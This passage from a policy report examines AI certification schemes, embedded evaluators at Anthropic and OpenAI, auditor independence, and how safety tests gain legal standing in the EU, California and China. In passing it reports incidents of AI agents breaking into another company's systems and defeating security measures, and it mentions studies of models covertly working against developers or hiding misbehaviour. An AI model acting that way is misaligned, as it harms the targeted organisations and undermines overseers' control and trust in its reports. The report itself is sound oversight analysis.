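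Developers could make their judgments easier to check by writing down, before testing starts, which results would change their minds. For example, Anthropic could announce that it will treat a model as having reached CB-2 if two of five biology experts give it a 4, or if generalist teams match specialists in three separate exercises. Some of these thresholds would turn out to be badly chosen. The company could still overrule them, but outsiders would see that it had, and it would have to explain why.

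## What makes an audit or certificate credible to the companies that deploy AI?

A company that deploys an AI system usually knows much less about it than the developer. The company didn't see the training, and it rarely employs people who could spend weeks trying to break the model. Before buying, it can look up benchmark scores, ask for a certificate or run its own trial.

### How practitioners use benchmark scores

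For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States about whether benchmarks informed their decisions. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. The product group was mostly engineers and managers, but also included a nurse and a venture capitalist.

All 19 people used benchmarks to compare models. In research, a better score was often enough to call a model better. People in product and policy wanted more evidence before they acted, and a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

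Their main complaint was that public benchmarks didn't match how people would use the model. A chief technology officer found no benchmarks for the kinds of data his customers cared about, so his company checked the model's work by hand. A scientist who built safety tests couldn't use public ones because his employer had its own policy on what counted as safe. A PhD student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice scores poorly predicted how models performed in the clinic.

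Hardy and colleagues compare these answers with a theory of why people adopt new technology. Benchmarks were easy to use, widely accepted and supported by working tools, so they did well on three of the theory's four conditions. They failed on the fourth because people in product and policy didn't expect benchmarks to give them the information they needed. One policy researcher said decisions about AI's effects on society require knowing what a model can do in absolute terms, whereas a benchmark mostly shows which model is ahead. A bank choosing an agent has the same problem, since the safest of five could still be too dangerous to connect to customers' accounts.

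The study is small, and many of the interviewees joined through colleagues or social media. Most of the product group seem to have built AI systems, so the interviews are weak evidence about procurement departments. But buyers could easily treat certificates the same way, rejecting suppliers that don't have one and then running their own trial on the rest.

### Three schemes that examine different things

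The most established AI certificate certifies compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, risk assessments, division of responsibilities and procedures for correcting mistakes. An auditor reads documents, interviews staff and checks that the company follows its own procedures. The standard sets no minimum score for a model. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services hold certificates.

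AILuminate and AIUC-1 test the product. MLCommons has used AILuminate to grade models from most of the large American developers. Early holders of AIUC-1 certificates include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and UiPath, which makes automation software.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AILuminate | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How a company manages AI risks | A system's replies to hazardous prompts | An agent's code, settings, logs and behaviour under attack |
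| Who assesses | A certification body, normally an accredited one | MLCommons, using evaluator models | AIUC runs the tests and an accredited auditor judges the evidence |
| What a good result means | The company's procedures met the standard | The system compared well with reference models | The agent and its controls met the standard |
| What the buyer still doesn't know | Whether a particular product is safe | How the system behaves with the buyer's data and tools | Whether the buyer's version and settings match the tested ones |

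A careful buyer would want evidence about both the supplier and its product. A supplier with excellent procedures could still sell an agent that leaks account records, and one whose agent is safe today could have no procedure for testing next month's update. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, but the supplier may replace the model behind its product several times in that period.

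AILuminate's grades are also mostly relative. Under the rules of its first full version, "Good" meant that a system gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe replies as a reference based on two small open models. If the reference gave unsafe replies to 2% of prompts, a "Good" system could give them to up to 3%. Only the top grade had a fixed limit, of 0.1%. A buyer who needs an absolute failure rate would have to ask for the numbers behind the grade.

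The companies that run or sell these schemes say the schemes build trust, which is a claim about marketing as much as safety. It would be more useful to know whether certified products cause fewer incidents than similar uncertified ones. AIUC-1 launched only in 2025, so there has been little time to find out.

Insurance could provide some of this evidence sooner. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) also arranges insurance for certified agents. An insurer loses money when an agent it has approved fails, so it has a reason to want accurate tests. Suppose it charges $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover on a certified agent. To make a profit, it has to expect average claims below $20,000, the equivalent of a 2% yearly chance of a full payout. If it charges $60,000 for the same cover without the certificate, it evidently thinks the certificate indicates a lower risk. But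 a low premium may just mean that the policy leaves out the most likely failures, which the buyer can check by reading the exclusions.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

In most certification schemes, the company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for failing clients may lose business to a more lenient one. International rules forbid an ISO certification body from advising a client on the management system it will audit, but the client can still choose a different certification body.

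AIUC-1 separates the roles less fully. The auditor is a separate firm, which is a real safeguard, but the auditor relies partly on AIUC's tests, and AIUC also wrote the standard and helped the client prepare.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which already required many plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which kept the old system.

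For the other group, they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

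Under the old system, a plant that passed its audit was almost as likely to be over the particulate limit as a plant chosen at random. Of every 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, but 93 passed. Even if all seven that failed were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed, or 56%. If false passes fell by 80%, about 10 would remain among 51 passes, and a plant that passed would have around a 20% chance of being over the limit.

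We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits, because the same plants got all of them. AI audits also differ from pollution audits. A second inspector can put the same instrument in the same chimney, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such risks may be premature.

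Many of the faults that worry deployers are easier to measure. A second laboratory could rerun a random sample of the attacks from an AIUC-1 audit and check whether the certified agent still resists them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

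Somebody would also have to choose and pay the auditors. In Gujarat, the regulator could change the rules for every plant. Lawmakers may do the same for AI, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Without a law, a group of large buyers or an insurer could keep a list of auditors, assign them at random and collect a standard fee from suppliers.

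### Evaluators inside the AI developers

Even a good certificate for an agent leaves out much of what could go wrong with its underlying model. The company selling the agent has often licensed the model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither the seller nor its auditor can see how the developer trained and tested the model. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies said they would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

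In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught incidents like this because they arose much earlier in development. A model may do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Safety also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. Apollo Research wants to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound.

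Anthropic went first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says it has begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

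OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. Apollo Research is studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The non-profit laboratory Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

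OpenAI's terms vary between assessors and are generally stricter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of any of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
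| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit | No veto over publication | Findings from talks with employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can disclose | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

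Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that the company skipped a safety test. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds proof elsewhere. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

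OpenAI can also ask for a delay, because its September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. But a hospital already using the model would keep using it without knowing about the fault. A fixed maximum delay, with private warnings to affected customers, would therefore be better for deployers than an open-ended one.

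Many researchers thought OpenAI had promised more, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee-like access" in September. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside its approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

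Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a deployer looking for an independent opinion should give its findings less weight.

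### The AI Evaluator Forum's rules

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, is trying to write such standards. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. In December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio were early users.

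On 18 September 2026, the forum published an open letter on embedded evaluation, signed by more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. The AI company shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
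- Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should be time-limited and only protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be safe if they reach them.
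- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce meets some of these conditions. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, apart from covering computing costs and providing equipment and workspace. The full report will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take complaints there. But OpenAI can ask to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than the letter's list, and Transluce has far less access than a senior employee.

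Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to the letter on access and redaction. Its choice of Accenture as another evaluator is harder to reconcile with the first condition. Accenture is a consulting firm that makes money helping businesses deploy AI, including Anthropic's, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture probably knows far more than METR about how a bank or hospital uses these systems, but it also has more to lose from upsetting Anthropic.

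Buyers could reasonably apply the same conditions to certificates. A co-founder of AIUC signed the letter in a personal capacity, which isn't inconsistent because the letter concerns evaluators at frontier AI companies. But an organisation that coaches, tests and helps insure the same client would struggle to meet the condition on other business.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is too weak. He imagines an evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares when he left, and gets funding from their father, who was asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and its donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks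 it can't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close, for example by barring evaluators from taking a job at the company for a year or two after an evaluation. OpenAI's protocol has a heading for such cooling-off periods. Evaluators' fear of losing access is harder to remove while each company decides whom to admit. They are in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat who wanted to be hired again the next year.

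### Does more access make an evaluation more trustworthy?

An evaluator has to find a fault and then report it. Access mainly helps with the first, and independence with the second. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that evaluators never report a fault that isn't there. With invented but plausible figures, three evaluators might compare like this:

| Evaluator | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of reporting it once found | Chance that the public learns of it | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
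|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and independent | 30% | 95% | 29% | 15% |
| Embedded and compromised | 80% | 30% | 24% | 16% |
| Embedded and independent | 80% | 95% | 76% | 6% |

The embedded but compromised evaluator finds far more faults than the distant one, but is slightly less useful to the public because it reports too few of them. It would match the distant evaluator by reporting just 36% of the faults it found, so a modest loss of independence can be worth accepting for much better access. In practice, outsiders don't know what share of the faults an evaluator finds or what share of those it reports.

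There are reasons to worry about METR's independence. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also rejects Anthropic's comparison of METR to the government examiners who work inside large banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

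METR's published reviews are some evidence that an evaluator does not only try to please its host. In May, METR (2026) found Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated research inadequately supported, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both disagreements were fairly mild, though, and neither review stopped a release, so METR's willingness to publish a finding that could cost Anthropic billions is still untested.

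Another problem is that even an honest evaluator may not be able to publish its evidence, because much of what it is given access to is secret. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. In November, it couldn't say the same about its deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

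Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that study, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that another expert might have interpreted differently.

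How useful this evidence is to a deployer depends on what it is deciding. A bank choosing between released models loses little from Transluce's agreement not to publish results on internal models, although the public may lose a lot. The bank would learn more from a repeatable test of its own agent than from a study of Anthropic's research speed. It needs embedded evaluators mainly for what its own tests can't reveal, such as whether the developer's training taught the model to hide misbehaviour.

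Companies could make secret evidence more credible without publishing it. A second evaluator, whom the company didn't choose, could examine a random sample of the redacted material and report only whether it agreed with the first evaluator's conclusions. This would work much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and the first evaluator wouldn't know in advance which of its judgments the second would check.

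## How does a new test or audit standard gain legal standing?

Buyers can trust a certificate even if it has no legal standing. But when one test legally counts as evidence of compliance, a better test without that status can struggle to compete.

Suppose a legislature wants AI models to resist misuse, and the established measure is HarmCheck, the invented refusal test. The legislature could require every model to refuse at least 95% of HarmCheck's requests. It could instead require "adequate resistance to misuse" and accept compliance with a standards body's document as proof. Or it could let evaluators with certain qualifications choose their own tests and make the judgment.

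| What the law fixes | How a successor gets in | How fast an outdated measure can go |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the pass mark | Lawmakers, or an agency they have authorised, amend the rule | Months if an agency can do it, often years if the legislature must |
| The standards body | The body writes a new standard and a public authority recognises it | Usually years, though the authority can withdraw recognition sooner |
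| The evaluator's qualifications | An evaluator starts using it | Immediately, but only for that evaluator's clients |

### Measures written into the law itself

The clearest fixed measures in AI law are thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's main AI safety law uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Both numbers are rough proxies for how dangerous a model might be, and they become less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ model two years later with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's.

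The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, after giving the European Parliament and the member states at least three months to object. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition once a year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt it.

A benchmark named in a law would become outdated much faster. If a law had named SWE-bench Pro when OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, the law would have needed amending by July.

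Lawmakers can partly avoid this by referring to a test "as amended" instead of to a particular version. The test's owner can then repair it without new legislation. But the owner, who may be a private company, can also make the legal requirement easier or harder without a vote.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

The AI Act sets only general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, and relies on standards bodies for the details. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but includes no method for measuring it.

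Harmonised standards give the detail of what the law requires. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for particular requirements. A committee of experts drafts them, and national standards bodies comment and usually vote. The Commission then checks whether the standards cover those requirements. If they do, it publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal.

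From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Companies can still prove compliance another way, but they have to make the whole case themselves. A company that uses a better bias test than the one in the standard could face more legal work than a competitor that uses the standard's test.

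Legal recognition of the old test adds to the inertia described earlier. In the example of three developers choosing between two tests, each got 7 if they all used the old test and 9 if they all used the new one. If legal recognition of the old test is worth another 3 to each developer, staying with it is worth 10, and they would be worse off even if they all agreed to switch. Once the Commission recognises the new test too, switching together is worth 12.

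The Commission can withdraw or restrict its recognition of a standard, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object to it. When a standards body revises a standard, the Commission has to recognise the new version separately. It often lets companies use either version for a transition period, which is a legal form of the overlap discussed earlier. If the standards bodies don't produce a standard the Commission has requested, it can write "common specifications" itself, and these also give a presumption of conformity.

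### Late standards and postponed duties

The AI Act standards are behind schedule. In May 2023, the Commission asked for them by the end of April 2025, but the first major draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, didn't reach public consultation until October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten their procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The Commission will then assess them.

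prEN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so even a recognised version wouldn't settle which robustness or bias test to run. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate that several AI companies already hold, but that certificate doesn't give its holder a presumption of conformity under the Act.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

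Missing standards were probably the main cause of the delay. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have started the duties once standards and other compliance tools were available, and no later than the two new dates. But the Commission also pointed to countries that had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities, and businesses had lobbied for a delay because of the costs. We can't tell whether the missing standards alone would have been enough to cause the delay. The final amendment uses fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

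### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet this duty. Its safety chapter gives examples of suitable methods, including question sets, red-teaming and trials of how much a model helps people, but lets the developer choose among them.

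A new test can qualify under this wording without an amendment. A developer that relied only on a saturated virology test would have trouble calling its evaluation state of the art. But the developer is the first to decide whether a test has fallen behind.

The Code has less legal effect than a harmonised standard. Under the Act, developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) slightly overstates the Code's effect by describing it as creating a presumption of compliance for developers that sign it.

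Martino Lena's main concern is that developers make important judgments that look like technical details. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, for example, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 25 and fails 35. Counting refusals as successes gives a score of 65%, leaving them out gives 53%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. If the developer's threshold for extra safeguards is 50%, the model needs them under the first two scoring rules but not the third.

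OpenAI made the cautious choice, and Martino Lena considers it defensible. But she points out that the company's system card doesn't distinguish this choice from a technical one. She wants the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, to publish a list of the points where developers have to make such judgments. Developers would then explain their choice at each point. This would make companies easier to compare even if they used different tests, though a company could still explain its choices vaguely.

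### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

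The power to run evaluations matters most for new tests, because the Office doesn't have to use the tests a developer chose. If it starts using a new test, developers will have a strong reason to run that test themselves first. The Office could therefore bring a better test into use much faster than a standards committee.

But a bad score on the Office's test wouldn't by itself prove a violation. The Office would still have to show that the developer had breached a duty. Martino Lena argues that companies' own criteria still partly define what compliance and safety mean. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the developers, which would give the Office more information but wouldn't settle how those terms should be defined.

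### NIST's draft guidance

The US Congress has passed no comparable law, so federal guidance on testing is voluntary. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft called AI 800-2 and took comments until the end of March. The draft recommends practices for choosing automated benchmarks for language models, running them and reporting the results.

The draft doesn't specify a particular benchmark, so it won't become obsolete when one saturates. An evaluator could replace HarmCheck with its successor and still follow the same advice on reporting uncertainty. But an evaluator could also follow that advice carefully while using a test that measures the wrong thing.

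The standard would not bind developers, in draft or final form. It could still gain some legal weight through California law, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks.

### The White House's unpublished tests

The White House has a separate, voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 and officials finished it by their August deadline. The order doesn't let the government approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

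When officials announced that the White House's voluntary AI testing framework was finished, they didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, the date of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

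Publishing the questions in a hacking test could help attackers and let the questions leak into models' training data, so there are good reasons to keep them secret. The case is much weaker for keeping secret which kinds of ability the test covers, how it defines success, or which version a model took. Without that information, a deployer can't tell what a good result means. The government could also replace the test with a much easier one, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

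### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Among other things, the frameworks must describe how developers assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they use outside evaluators. The state's Attorney General can enforce the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

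A new test gains standing under SB 53 when a developer adds it to its framework. If adding or dropping a test materially changes the framework, the developer has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer risks a penalty for quietly skipping a test only if its framework says it will run that test.

SB 53 takes a "trust but verify" approach, an idea from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that preceded it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

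That argument is strongest while nobody knows which tests are good. It also depends on the state being able to check what companies tell it, and Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Contributors to the work know the subject well, but some have since taken jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, which SB 53 regulates. Others have joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports under the law.

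### Qualified evaluators under SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry for AI auditors in general.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. An organisation can therefore introduce a new test through its own application, without the state having to choose a test for everyone. Designated organisations report their methods and any changes to their application information every year, starting at least 12 months after designation. The statute does not require them to get approval before changing a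 benchmark, though the agency might add such a rule.

The agency can suspend or end an evaluator's designation for reasons that include failing to follow appropriate standards, conflicts of interest and incompetence. Removing a bad test is less straightforward because, although the agency must "regularly review" its requirements and criteria, the law sets no timetable and doesn't define when a benchmark is too outdated to use.

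A developer doesn't have to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could show the court that its model had passed, and the injured person could reply that the test was saturated. Such an audit protects the developer much less than a presumption of conformity would, but the court can consider a test's faults without waiting for an agency to withdraw the test.

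An earlier draft of SB 813 would have given technical standards a larger role. The audits it covered included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Because SB 53 mainly requires developers to follow their own frameworks, such an audit could confirm that a company had run the test it promised, even if that test was no longer useful.

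AB 1405 takes longer to have an effect because the agency has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, unregistered auditors can't sell or conduct the audits the bill covers. The state can remove registered auditors who break the rules, including those on independence. Lawmakers weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

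OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. The alliance feared that California would end up with separate auditing rules. The concern is reasonable, since a developer could face different audits in different states. However, SB 813 directs the agency to align with existing standards where practicable and to accept substantially similar audits that meet its requirements.

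### From voluntary audits to mandatory standards

Illinois has already gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

California may follow. Later in September, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), citing apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and incidents in which AI agents defeated security measures. The order directed agencies to speed up the two new laws and brought together a group of experts to recommend further changes. Their recommendations, released on 18 November and summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies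 and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

The legislature would have to turn Newsom's AI safety recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wolffe (2026) reports in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom is also planning an order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster.

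A state baseline would take some of the choice of standards away from companies and make the state responsible for keeping those standards current. If the baseline named particular tests, the agency would need staff who could audit the questions and authority to replace a test within weeks. If it only required "adequate" testing, California would have much the same problem as the EU, with companies deciding first what was adequate. Mandatory audits would also need enough qualified auditors. Johnson reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of relying on them.

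### China's state-built benchmark

China's government is building its own AI safety benchmark. In July 2026, a research centre led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help create it. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark will cover six areas, from privacy protection to "value alignment", and 31 specific risks in five categories. It will combine automated attacks and stress tests with human oversight. The centre said that existing frameworks weren't good enough and that industry needed a standard testing platform to support compliance.

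The numbers 31 and five also appear in TC260-003, which a Chinese national standards committee issued in 2024 for companies offering generative AI to the public. A company following it builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Companies can therefore use different questions with the same pass mark.

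This can make results hard to compare. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 30% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones. It passes if 20% of the questions are hard, because 92.4% of its answers are acceptable, but fails if 40% are hard, because the figure drops to 86.8%. A shared state benchmark would remove this source of variation, which may be one reason to build it.

The government could also replace outdated questions without persuading each company to switch. But companies that help write a test may learn enough to prepare their own models for it, so the centre would need to keep some questions secret from them. Deployers outside China can't assume the test measures what they mean by safety. In TC260-003, the first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", so a model could lose marks for political speech that would be legal elsewhere.

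### Flexible wording or a fixed test

The case for flexible wording in laws is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities. METR's TH1.1 task suite was nearly saturated within weeks of its release, while the EU's standards bodies needed more than two years to get their first major draft AI standard to public consultation. If a law specified one test of whether models can help make biological weapons, developers could soon be required to run a test on which every new model scores near the maximum. Companies might then run the required test and neglect better ones.

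A company that chooses its own tests can choose ones that make its model look safe. Even if the company is honest, a regulator may be unable to tell whether its model is safer than a competitor's. Flexible legal wording also makes violations harder to prove. A regulator can easily show that a company didn't run a required test, but a dispute over whether an evaluation was "state of the art" could continue after the model is no longer sold.

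Lawmakers could combine approaches by requiring a small set of common tests for comparing models and separately requiring developers to look for dangerous capabilities with the best methods available. A model that passed the common tests would still need the second evaluation, so passing a saturated test wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous model legal. The regulator could check some of the developers' choices by running tests of its own, as the AI Office can.

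The common tests should have an expiry date. For example, the law could recognise each one for a year and let the regulator renew it only after independent experts had checked a random sample of its questions. The regulator would also need power to suspend a test immediately if its results were obscuring a danger. An expiry date would sometimes remove a test that was still useful, but renewing a sound test takes fairly little work, and somebody would finally be responsible for deciding whether to keep it.

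## How long does acceptance take, and what shortens it?

Nobody has directly measured how long a new AI safety standard takes to be accepted. The available evidence comes from a few AI benchmarks with known dates and from some other fields that kept good records of how they replaced an important measure.

### Dates for AI benchmarks

Nobody announces the day a benchmark becomes standard, so the third column of this table gives a dated sign of use instead.

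| Benchmark | Published | Sign of use | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | March 2023, in OpenAI's GPT-4 results | No general notice, though some leading developers had stopped reporting it by 2026 |
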